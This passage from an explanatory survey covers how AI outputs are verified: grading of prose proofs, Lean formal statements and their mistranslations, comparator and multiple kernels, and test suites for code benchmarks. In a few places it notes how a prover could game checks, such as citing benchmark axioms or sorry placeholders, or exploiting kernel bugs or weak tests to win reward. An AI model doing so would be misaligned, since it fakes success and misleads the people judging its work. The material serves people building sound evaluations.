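where $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof and $R_Z$ measures the accuracy and quality of the policy's own assessment. A worthless proof that the policy calls perfect earns 0. If the policy instead gives it a score of 0 and explains the errors properly, it earns 0.24. Only a complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

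As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, so the researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof. If enough critiques assigned the lowest score and the meta-verifier confirmed them, that score became the label. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the critiques, the proof was labeled correct. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely. DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but gives no figure.

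Repeated checks help only with errors that the grader sometimes detects. If each check had an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 checks would find it 96% of the time, but they would never find a flaw that the grader always misses. Experts who graded the system's final contest proofs gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. This is outside evidence that the grader isn't easy to fool, because the system searched through many candidate proofs for each problem and selected the ones its grader rated highest.

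### Errors that graders miss

Average accuracy can hide a high false-positive rate. Yang and colleagues sorted the 97 incorrect proofs in their test set by type of error and measured how often the 8-billion-parameter models rejected them:

| Type of error | Share of incorrect proofs | Rejected by starting model | Rejected by ProofVerifier-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
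| Invented results | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |
| Unjustified assumptions | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

Overall, ProofVerifier-8B accepted about 43% of the incorrect proofs, and the starting model accepted about 56%. Wen and colleagues used the same starting model to judge reasoning on AIME. They gave it a different task and combined several verdicts, so the 56% error rate doesn't apply directly to their results. But the true share of correct answers with sound reasoning may well be lower than their 70%.

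Gaps are the most common error in this set, and they are hard to detect because the grader has to notice that something is missing. The grader is also weak at catching subtle errors in definitions. In one topic of *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, experts attributed most failures to false statements, while the model judge attributed them to a wrong choice of algorithm. The experts also disagreed with each other about partial credit. Agreement between two of them fell from a kappa of 0.77 to 0.48 when they graded proofs written under a different prompt.

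Model judges also tend to grade as if the problem statement were true. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a problem whose "if and only if" claim about minimum spanning trees (sets of links that connect a network with the least total weight) is false in one direction. Some models gave a valid counterexample, and the judges deducted points because the problem had asked for a proof. In an abstract algebra problem with a false claim, human graders gave 0 to supposed proofs that the model judges rewarded. A policy trained with such judges would learn to write supposed proofs of whatever the prompt asserts.

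Asking models to prove false statements can also make errors easy to detect. In the BrokenArXiv benchmark, Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove statements that recent research has refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to check whether the response claims one. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and three of the five disagreements were the human's mistakes. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't find a proof in the other 91.

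This method can't detect a flawed proof of a true theorem, because the judge never examines the argument. To test whether models can prove true research results, Dekoninck and colleagues require formal proofs in Lean.

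## What a formal proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement and a proof, as in this small example:

```lean
theorem small_example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
```

The statement is everything between the first colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Here the proof is a single tactic, a command that tries to build a proof automatically. Longer proofs combine many tactics with earlier theorems, often from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

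Tactics can be complicated programs, but a bug in one shouldn't make Lean accept a false theorem. As Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, Lean passes the finished proof to a small checking program, the kernel. The kernel tests whether each inference follows the rules of Lean's logic. It rejects a proof with any missing step, whereas graders of prose proofs often overlook gaps.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms (claims Lean accepts without proof) that the proof relies on. The statement may still be true if the kernel rejects the proof, and the model may have had a sound argument that it couldn't express in Lean.

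### From the problem to the score

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, divide the path from a math problem to a reported score into five steps:

1. Someone chooses a problem in ordinary language.
2. A person or a model translates it into a formal statement.
3. A prover, usually a language model, writes a proof.
4. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement.
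5. A scoring program counts the accepted proofs and reports a rate.

Only the fourth step has a mathematical guarantee, and an error in the first step can pass through all the others. For example, a problem in the ProverBench benchmark gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$ with two variables swapped, so even a perfect translation of the problem would be false.

The second step determines statement fidelity, or whether the formal statement means the same as the informal problem. The Lean Language Reference makes the same distinction in *Validating a Lean Proof*, explaining that Lean can confirm that a theorem has a valid proof, but not that the theorem is the one its author had in mind.

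A proof checker's false-positive rate depends on whether proofs are judged against the formal statement or the informal problem. The rate is close to zero for the formal statement, but for the informal problem it also includes every valid proof of a mistranslated statement. The share of such proofs varies from dataset to dataset.

### A short problem, line by line

One of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' examples defines $P=t^2-12t+180$ for days $t$ from 1 to 6 and asks on which day $P$ equals 160. The answer is day 2. This is a lightly simplified version of the Lean translation:

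```lean
theorem find_day (t : ℕ)
    (first : 1 ≤ t) (last : t ≤ 6) :
    t^2 - 12*t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and declares that $t$ is a natural number, which in Lean means 0, 1, 2 and so on. The second line gives the assumptions that $t$ is at least 1 and at most 6. The third line is the claim that the formula equals 160 exactly when $t$ is 2. The last line is a placeholder that the prover must replace with a proof.

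Lean compiles this without an error, but it is not the faithful translation it looks like. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction on them gives 0 when the true result is negative. For $t=2$, the first part of the formula is $4-24$, which Lean evaluates as 0 instead of −20, so the whole formula equals 180. This makes the left side of the claim false while the right side is true, so the theorem is false and no prover can prove it.

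Declaring $t$ as an integer would fix the statement. Writing the formula as `t^2 + 180 - 12*t` would also fix it, because the subtraction then never goes below zero. This kind of error is easy to miss because a mathematician would treat the two orders of terms as identical.

### How a translation changes the problem

In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, so $2/0=0$, and dividing natural numbers discards the remainder. In one problem, the goal is to find the smallest integer $n$ with $1/2 < n/9$, which is 5. In the Lean version, $1/2$ is 0 and $n/9$ is 0 until $n$ reaches 9. The smallest $n$ is therefore 9, and the statement that it is 5 is false.

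A missing condition can make a problem easier or impossible, depending on where it was. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier, but some of their own examples became impossible. One competition problem is to prove that the pairs among 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early version in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, didn't require the points to be distinct. That version is false, because if all 997 points are in the same place, there is only one midpoint.

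A textbook exercise in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, became almost trivial when it was translated into Lean. The original is about groups, which are sets with an operation such as addition. It asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup, a normal Sylow $p$-subgroup, for some prime $p$ that divides 312. The Lean version doesn't require $p$ to be prime, so a prover can choose $p=1$ and give the subgroup that contains only the identity element. This avoids the counting argument the exercise is meant to teach.

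If the missing condition was inside an assumption, the assumptions may contradict each other. A problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 statements, concerns a sequence in which

$$\sum_{d\mid n} a_d = 2^n$$

for every positive integer $n$, where the sum runs over the divisors $d$ of $n$. The task is to prove that $n$ divides $a_n$. The Lean version assumes the equation for every natural number, including 0. Lean gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the left side is 0, while the right side is $2^0=1$. The theorem therefore assumes that $0=1$.

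If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, a prover can derive any conclusion from them without using the mathematics of the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an example from CombiBench, a problem about an infinite repeating word of a's and b's whose shortest period is $N$. The formal translation assumed that no number below $N$ is a period, but 0 is below $N$ and counts as a period, because every word matches itself when shifted by 0 places. A model can derive the contradiction in a few lines and then conclude whatever the theorem claims. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because the formal theorem is true. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

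Translators also drop parts of a question. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then asks when the two sides of the inequality are equal. Several copies of miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition-style problems, include only the inequality, so a prover gets full credit without answering the second part. A checker given only the Lean code can't detect the omission, because the inequality alone is a valid theorem.

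Proving a simplified formal statement can look like a discovery. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved the Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than what Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Counting faults in five benchmarks

To find such faults at scale, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote 12 automatic checks and ran them on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, including many modified copies. When a check finds a subtraction $a-b$ of natural numbers, it tries to prove $b \le a$ from the theorem's assumptions and reports a warning if it can't. Other checks do the same for division by zero and for functions such as the square root. Another check searches small values for a counterexample, and another tries to derive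 a contradiction from the assumptions.

The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 (399 in one passage of the paper) were mechanically certified, for example by a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions conflict. Dividing these counts by the 10,318 problems in the 13 datasets gives 47% and 3.9%, but these are not the shares of problems that have a fault or are certainly wrong.

The total counts many problems more than once. Seven of the 13 datasets are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements in different splits. FormalMath appears both in full and as a 425-problem subset. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. The team checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, and 42 were real problems. But the checks miss most omissions because they don't compare the Lean code with the original problem.

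Of the 398 certified findings, 208 come from ProverBench, and by the published counts, about 199 of those appear to be axioms declared in the problem files. An extra axiom is dangerous because a prover can cite it without proof, but it doesn't show that the theorem itself is mistranslated. FormalMath has 141 certified findings, 55 of them counterexamples, in 5,560 problems. This rate of about 2.5% is closer to an error rate for a single dataset, although it counts findings instead of problems and leaves out faults that only a reader of the original problem would notice.

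Language models can do some of this reading. The team gave several models 92 informal problems with their Lean versions and asked about six kinds of error, one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the labeled errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were correct. GPT-5.2 found 91%, and 24% of its reports were correct. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more precise. At these rates, a model can help select which statements people should examine first, but it can't replace human review.

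### Corrections that raise and lower scores

Faulty statements can make a prover look weaker or stronger than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written, each with a mechanically proven fault. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three of them and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, and neither had solved any of the originals. But the provers the team tested did worse on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, than on the original, because some of the original statements were too weak and correcting them made them harder.

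In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the Lean statements of all 488 miniF2F problems with their informal versions and corrected more than 300 of them. Sixteen of the original Lean statements were unprovable, for reasons such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. Many others were simplified, some so much that a contestant who proved only the simplified version would get little or no credit.

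The next table shows how many problems DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved in the test half of the benchmark, given 32 attempts at each problem. The totals in the last row are calculated from the published percentages.

| Test problems | Original statements | Corrected statements |
|---|---|---|
| Originally unprovable (13) | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified (40) | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified (45) | 37 | 27 |
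| All test problems (244) | 179 (73.4%) | 166 (68.1%) |

The overall score fell by about five points. This net change combines five new successes with at least 17 losses, so it understates how much the faults had distorted individual results.

The team also tested the whole process from informal text to accepted proof. One model translated each problem into Lean, another tried to prove the translation, and people compared the proved theorem with the original competition problem. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. Excluding proofs of oversimplified versions lowered the score to 49.2%.

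On the corrected benchmark, the same pair scored 74.2% and 69.7%. The translating model starts from the informal text, which the team had also corrected, so it was more likely to produce the right theorem. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 40% to 70%, but the 40% matches the score of a different prover. The same pair of models gained about 20 points.

A stricter version of the benchmark restores the original wording of the competition problems. If a problem asks for a value, the statement no longer contains it, so the model must find the value before proving it correct. The best pair scored 61.5% on this version. Many formal benchmarks include the answer in the statement, so they test whether a model can confirm an answer, which is often easier than finding one.

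If the answer is left blank and the model can fill it with any mathematical expression, the model could write "the smallest number that satisfies the conditions" and prove that this is correct. The checker would need a rule about which expressions count as answers, much as Math-Verify has a rule against restating an inequality.

### How well models translate into Lean

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language, and its reported success rate depends heavily on the grader. Ospanov and colleagues tested two specialized translators, Herald and Kimina, on the original test half of miniF2F. Lean experts checked the translations, and so did a language model, which turned each formal statement back into ordinary language and compared the result with the original problem.

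| Translator | Attempts per problem | Correct according to the model | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

The model was far too lenient with 128 attempts and too strict with one. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the model is more likely to hallucinate when judging many translations. Probability alone could produce the same pattern, since a judge that wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations, with independent errors, has a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 128 bad ones. The two columns may also describe different translations, because with 128 attempts the experts checked only the first translation that compiled.

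On the version with the original competition wording, Kimina's accuracy with 128 attempts fell to 75.4% by the experts' count but was still 98.4% by the model judge's. These rates are for 2025 models, and the much larger formalizations of 2026 suggest that translation has improved since. The gap between expert and model grading is the more lasting result, because a dataset builder who filters translations with a model judge may keep many wrong ones.

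Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) try to detect bad translations through their logical consequences in *The Faithfulness Gap*. For each informal problem, a model writes test statements that should either follow from the problem or imply it. The system translates these statements into Lean and tries to prove that each has the same relation to the candidate translation. Both kinds of test are needed because a translation that is too strong still implies everything the original does, and one that is too weak still follows from everything that implies the original.

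On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, the method detected 89.6% of the mistranslations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful translations. A language-model judge detected 63.3% of the mistranslations, and checking whether the code compiled detected 41.2%. Using the method's score to choose among candidate translations reduced the rate of unfaithful translations by 47%.

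The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Mohammad and Sheikh define a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the formal versions that competent mathematicians would accept. But any two theorems are provably equivalent, because each can be proved without the other. By this definition, "2 + 2 = 4" would be a faithful translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The method can tell true statements apart in practice because its proof search stops after 30 seconds, before it finds most proofs of equivalence between unrelated theorems. With a stronger prover, it could therefore miss more translations that cover only half of a problem. Automatic translation of the test statements can also introduce new errors.

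### What is still hard to state

Some mathematics is hard to state in Lean because its library, Mathlib, lacks the necessary definitions. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. These lines only define the objects in the conjecture and do not prove it. An error in any of the definitions could change what the statement means.

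The range of mathematics that people can state in Lean is growing quickly. Axiom Math announced in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* that it had translated an algebraic geometry reference of about 7,500 pages into 16 million lines of Lean. Researchers and AI agents can import the Lean definitions into new work, so task coverage in that field is much higher than a year earlier.

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) observe in *LeanSide* that most translation benchmarks use polished, textbook-style text. Students' proofs are often fragmentary, ambiguous or wrong. A system that checks them must translate the mistakes faithfully too, because if the translator silently repaired a flawed step, Lean would approve an argument the student never made. The same applies to checking a language model's prose proof with Lean.

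### Axioms and independent checkers

Even if the theorem is stated faithfully, a proof may rely on an axiom that the benchmark's designers didn't intend to allow. *Axioms* in The Lean Language Reference warns that a false axiom undermines any proof that depends on it. If a file declares the desired theorem as an axiom, a prover can cite that axiom instead of proving the theorem.

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A scoring program can reject a proof if the list includes anything other than Lean's three standard axioms. For instance, the entry `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is unfinished.

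Benchmark files usually contain `sorry` in place of each missing proof, and Lean then lets later code use the unproved statement as if it were a theorem. A prover could therefore cite the benchmark's copy of the problem instead of solving it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which records the statement without making it available to other proofs. They also advise against allowing `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. A proof that uses it depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel.

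For proofs from an untrusted source, Lean's manual recommends a stricter program called comparator. It counts any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as untrusted. Someone first writes the intended theorem in a trusted file, and the prover submits a second file with a proof. Comparator accepts the submission only if it passes three tests:

- The theorem matches the trusted version exactly, including every definition it uses.
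- The proof uses only permitted axioms.
- Every selected kernel accepts the proof.

Comparator also compiles the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can't tamper with the check. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark of formal mathematics, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution.

Checking a proof with several kernels protects against programming errors in any one of them. Lean's kernel and the software around it have had bugs that let invalid proofs through, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on one of these bugs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that the logic it implements is consistent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases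 their reward. But Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

Comparator can't check the trusted file. If the person who wrote it left out a condition, every kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### Proofs too long to read

This limitation matters more now that many major results come with Lean proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem and a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among the theorems that now have formal proofs. In November 2026, an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, and mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

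The longest of these projects is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments that emerged during the work.

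The proof's 43.1 million lines are too many for anyone to read. If the kernel has checked them, people only need to read the final theorem and its definitions. The Xena blog estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the classification theorem means. AI wrote these too, and as of mid-November the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit none of the infinite families.

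The post argues that the proof itself is the best evidence that the definitions are correct. It is good evidence that no mistake removed a real simple group from the list, because the theorem would then be false and Axiom's agents couldn't have proved it. But if a mistake made a definition too broad, so that the list included groups that don't belong on it, the theorem would be weaker and still provable.

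Checking a proof can also take more memory than a reviewer's computer has. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine.

Sometimes the Lean code covers a different theorem from the one the paper announces. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematical results it published in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4.

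## Test suites for self-contained programs

Most coding datasets judge a program by running it on a fixed list of inputs and comparing each output with a stored one. *CodeContests+* (2025), a dataset of competition problems with generated tests, lists the usual verdicts, among them "accepted", "wrong answer" and "time limit exceeded". An accepted program produced the right output for every input on the list, within the time and memory limits. It may still fail on any input that isn't on the list, whereas a formal proof of correctness would cover all possible inputs.

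*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes test suites as one-sided checks. Failing a test is evidence that a program is wrong, while passing only means that the tests detected no error. A failure is not conclusive either, because the test may be wrong.

### A wrong program that passes

One task in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a ChatGPT solution that amounts to this:

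```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line sorts the shared elements, but the third turns them back into a set, which has no guaranteed order.

| First list | Second list | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4,3,2,8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [5,3,2,8] | [3,2] | [2,3] | [2,3] |
| [4,3,2,8] | [3,2,4] | [2,3,4] | [2,3,4] |
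| [6,8,1] | [6,8,1] | [1,6,8] | [8,1,6] |

The program passes the first three tests, which come from HumanEval. Python's standard implementation stores a small set in a table with eight slots and places each whole number according to its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore happen to come out in order, while 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first. Adding more tests would not expose the bug if all their shared elements were below 8.

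HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per task on average. To find out how many wrong programs these tests miss, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which generates more inputs. For each task, ChatGPT writes about 30 inputs, and EvalPlus produces roughly 1,000 more by making small changes to existing inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per task.

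GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the new ones, so about one in seven of its accepted programs was wrong. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT on the original tests and beat it by only two tasks on the new ones. The benchmark's weakness didn't depend on these models, which are all long out of date.

The EvalPlus team later gave MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, 35 times as many tests, according to its *Benchmarks*. For the 399 problems the team kept, the average rose from 3.1 tests per problem to 108.5, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*. Researchers have since used the two versions to compare training on weak and strong tests.

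The choice of tests matters more than the number. Liu and colleagues selected about 14 tests per task that caught wrong programs written by other models, and these lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%. About 11 tests per task, selected to run every branch of the reference solution, lowered it only to 86.0%. A test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault, as the first three tests in the table do.

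Generating tests from a reference solution also copies its mistakes into the expected outputs. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%). One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of every month because Python evaluates "and" before "or". No original test used such a date. If EvalPlus had kept this solution, a generated test for 31 December 1999 would have rejected every correct program. The team therefore rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before generating tests.

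### Problems with several correct outputs

A problem from the competition site Codeforces gives a range of whole numbers and asks for two different numbers in it, one of which divides the other. For the range 1 to 10, the stored output might be "1 2", but "3 9" is also correct, and a text comparison would reject it. The problem needs a purpose-written checker, which competition organizers call a special judge. This program needs only the input and the response to test whether the two numbers differ, both lie in the range, and one divides the other.

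HardTests is a set of 26,600 competition problems, 25.4% of which need a special judging function (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *HARDTESTGEN*). Some of these allow a list in any order, and others allow any sequence of moves that reaches a goal. For the other problems in the set, a program's output must match the expected text exactly, except for spaces at the ends of lines.

Decimal output also needs a special checking function, since two correct programs can round differently in the last digit. As with math answers, the checker has to allow a small numerical error, ideally the tolerance stated in the problem.

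A checker can have bugs that make it accept wrong answers or reject valid ones. *CodeHacker* (2026), which uses language models to look for such bugs, describes one checker that ignores whether an array is sorted and another that rejects a valid answer in reverse order. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) had a language model write checkers and then review them, using 700 problems that needed one. The review raised the pass rate by 27.5%, mainly through stricter validity checks and more reasonable error tolerances.

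Interactive problems, in which the program sends queries and receives replies, need another component. *AutoCode* (2025) uses an interactor, a program that replies to the queries and then gives the verdict.

Many dataset builders leave out problems that need a special judge. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes all of them to avoid inconsistent verdicts. If the share of these problems in HardTests is typical, this rule excludes about a quarter of tasks.

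### Correct programs that are too slow

Competition problems usually require a method that is efficient as well as correct, and small inputs can't distinguish an efficient program from a slow one. He et al. give the example of adding up the lengths of the paths from every node to the root in a tree, a branching network in which each node has one such path. A naive program walks each path separately. In a random tree the paths are short, so 100,000 nodes take roughly a million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, the same program needs about 5 billion steps and runs out of time. It would still pass a test suite made up only of random trees, even very large ones.

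According to He and colleagues, 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests, an earlier dataset from DeepMind, give correct results but are too slow to pass the human-written tests. Language models are especially prone to exceeding the time limit, which accounted for 30.0% of incorrect programs by the three models the team tested, compared with 14.9% of those by people.

Time limits also make the verdict depend on the machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when unchanged programs were rerun on the computers that were also doing the training, their speed rankings against human solutions moved by 41 percentile points on average. The team switched to isolated machines because a program near the time limit could otherwise pass on one run and fail on the next.

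### How HardTests builds a suite

Official competition tests are mostly private, so builders have to generate their own. For HardTests, GPT-4o wrote up to three of four kinds of input for each problem:

- **Small inputs**, which the model writes directly, following the examples in the problem.
- **Random inputs**, from a generator program that covers the full permitted range.
- **Inputs for each type of answer**, which replace the random ones on problems with answers such as "Yes" and "No". Without them, nearly every input might have the answer "No", and a program that always prints "No" would pass.
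- **Hacking inputs**, which the model designs after describing flawed solutions and the situations in which they would fail.

A published example shows why the mixture helps. The task is to decide whether repeated multiplication by 2 and 3 can turn a number $n$ into $m$. An incorrect program might check only whether $n$ divides $m$, and so wrongly report that 1 can become 5. GPT-4o's generator for impossible cases always picks an $m$ that $n$ doesn't divide, so it never exposes this error. The hacking generator pairs an $n$ from 1 to 5 with an enormous $m$ to slow down brute-force searches. It would almost certainly expose the error too, because $n$ often divides such an $m$ and the quotient usually has prime factors other than 2 and 3.

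GPT-4o also writes a validator, a program that removes inputs that break the problem's rules. The expected outputs come from up to eight human solutions. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline keeps the outputs they agree on. This protects against a mistake in one solution but not against a mistake that both share.

The process costs about $0.23 per problem but doesn't work for every problem. He and colleagues collected 47,100 problems, of which 32,500 had a known solution and used ordinary text input and output. They obtained tests for 26,600, or 56% of the original collection. The main causes of failure in the last step were faulty reference solutions, outputs that didn't agree and a lack of valid inputs.

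The team measured the quality of the tests by comparing the tests' verdicts with official ones. The comparison used programs that language models wrote for 1,253 problems and programs that humans wrote for 800. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over four difficulty levels. TACO is another earlier dataset.

| Author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
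| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0%, 79.0% | 51.6%, 86.0% | 79.2%, 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2%, 78.9% | 61.8%, 89.6% | 81.5%, 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8%, 75.4% | 84.7%, 89.0% | 93.2%, 96.5% |
| People | 81.5%, 80.8% | 77.9%, 86.3% | 79.1%, 93.0% |

HardTests accepts more of the correct programs than TACO in every row. Its precision is slightly lower on human programs but higher on the models' programs, so a better suite can reduce both kinds of error at once, at least when the older suite contains bad tests.

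Precision is much lower on hard problems than on average. At the highest difficulty level, only 17.8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 55.9% of those that passed HardTests. Precision is low partly because a weak model writes few correct solutions to hard problems.

Most of the improvement came from the generator programs. Precision for the 7-billion-parameter model was 42.4% with only the small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly. Adding the random and answer-type inputs raised it to 64.7%, and adding the hacking inputs raised it to 79.2%. Recall fell by only 0.6 points in total.

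He and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests. They evaluated the results on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

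The gain over the original model in one attempt amounts to one problem. Within ten attempts, the two trained models differ by eight problems, but He and colleagues report only one run with each suite, so chance could explain part of that difference.

### Tests aimed at faulty programs

Models that write tests tend to cover ordinary cases. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw this even when they rewarded a model for how much of the code its tests ran, and they had to increase the reward for rarely used branches. Another remedy is to give the model wrong programs and ask for inputs on which they fail.

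*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses faulty programs to generate tests, in a method called RobustTests. A model writes subtly faulty solutions, and the pipeline keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The model then writes inputs that a correct solution should handle but at least one faulty program gets wrong. After validation, the pipeline groups the tests by which faulty programs they catch and picks from different groups to avoid redundancy. *EvolveCoder* (2026) does something similar over several rounds, generating new tests against 64 candidate solutions per problem.

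The validator rejected about 30% of the raw RobustTests inputs as invalid. Zhang and colleagues inspected the accepted tests by hand and found that about 10% were still invalid. One of these invalid tests is for a problem about a tree whose edges have unknown whole-number lengths of at least 1. The program receives each node's total distance to all the others and must recover the lengths.

In the faulty test, eight nodes form a chain, and the totals for the first two are 32 and 28. Moving from the first node to the second brings seven nodes closer and leaves one farther away, so the total should fall by six times the length of the edge between them. It falls by 4, which makes the length 2/3, so no valid tree fits this input. The reference solution rounds the length down and prints 0. The test uses that as the expected output, and correct programs from Qwen3-32B failed it.

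The validator checked that the network was a tree and the numbers were in range, but not that a solution existed. Checking that can be as hard as solving the problem. HardTests instructs GPT-4o to skip any condition whose check would take too long or make the code too complex.

A single invalid test is enough to reject a correct program if the reward requires passing every test. If 10% of tests were invalid at random, a suite of 40 would contain at least one invalid test 98.5% of the time. The actual share of affected problems is probably lower, because invalid tests are likely to cluster in problems with hidden conditions. RobustTests reduces the effect of invalid tests by giving partial credit. A program that passes every test earns 1.1, one that passes none earns −0.1, and any other program earns 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes.

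Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with several test suites, each limited to about 40 tests per problem. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained with CodeContests+ scored 65.4%. The model trained with RobustTests scored 68.4% with partial credit and 67.8% with an all-or-nothing reward, so most of its lead comes from the tests rather than from partial credit. Without the validator, the all-or-nothing score dropped to 66.0%.

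The team's reproduction of the HardTests method scored 65.3%, slightly below the 65.8% for tests that a model wrote directly. This is hard to reconcile with the large difference in precision that He and colleagues measured. The limit of 40 tests may have removed much of the advantage of generator programs, or a strong model may make fewer of the errors that those programs catch.

### What stricter tests reject

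Chambon and colleagues directly measured the downside of stricter tests. They started with CodeContests problems that had both correct and incorrect human solutions, and confirmed that the correct ones passed the original tests. They then had a language model write input generators, and used the outputs on which at least two correct solutions agreed as the expected outputs.

On 257 problems from a random sample, the new tests cut the average false-positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. The share of supposedly correct programs that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. Taken at face value, these figures lower $J$ from 0.92 to 0.88, so the stricter suite separates correct programs from wrong ones slightly less well. But some of the programs labeled correct had bugs that the original tests had missed, and rejecting those is an improvement. The team inspected individual problems to find out which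 explanation applied:

| Problem | Wrong programs accepted | "Correct" programs accepted | Explanation | Decision |
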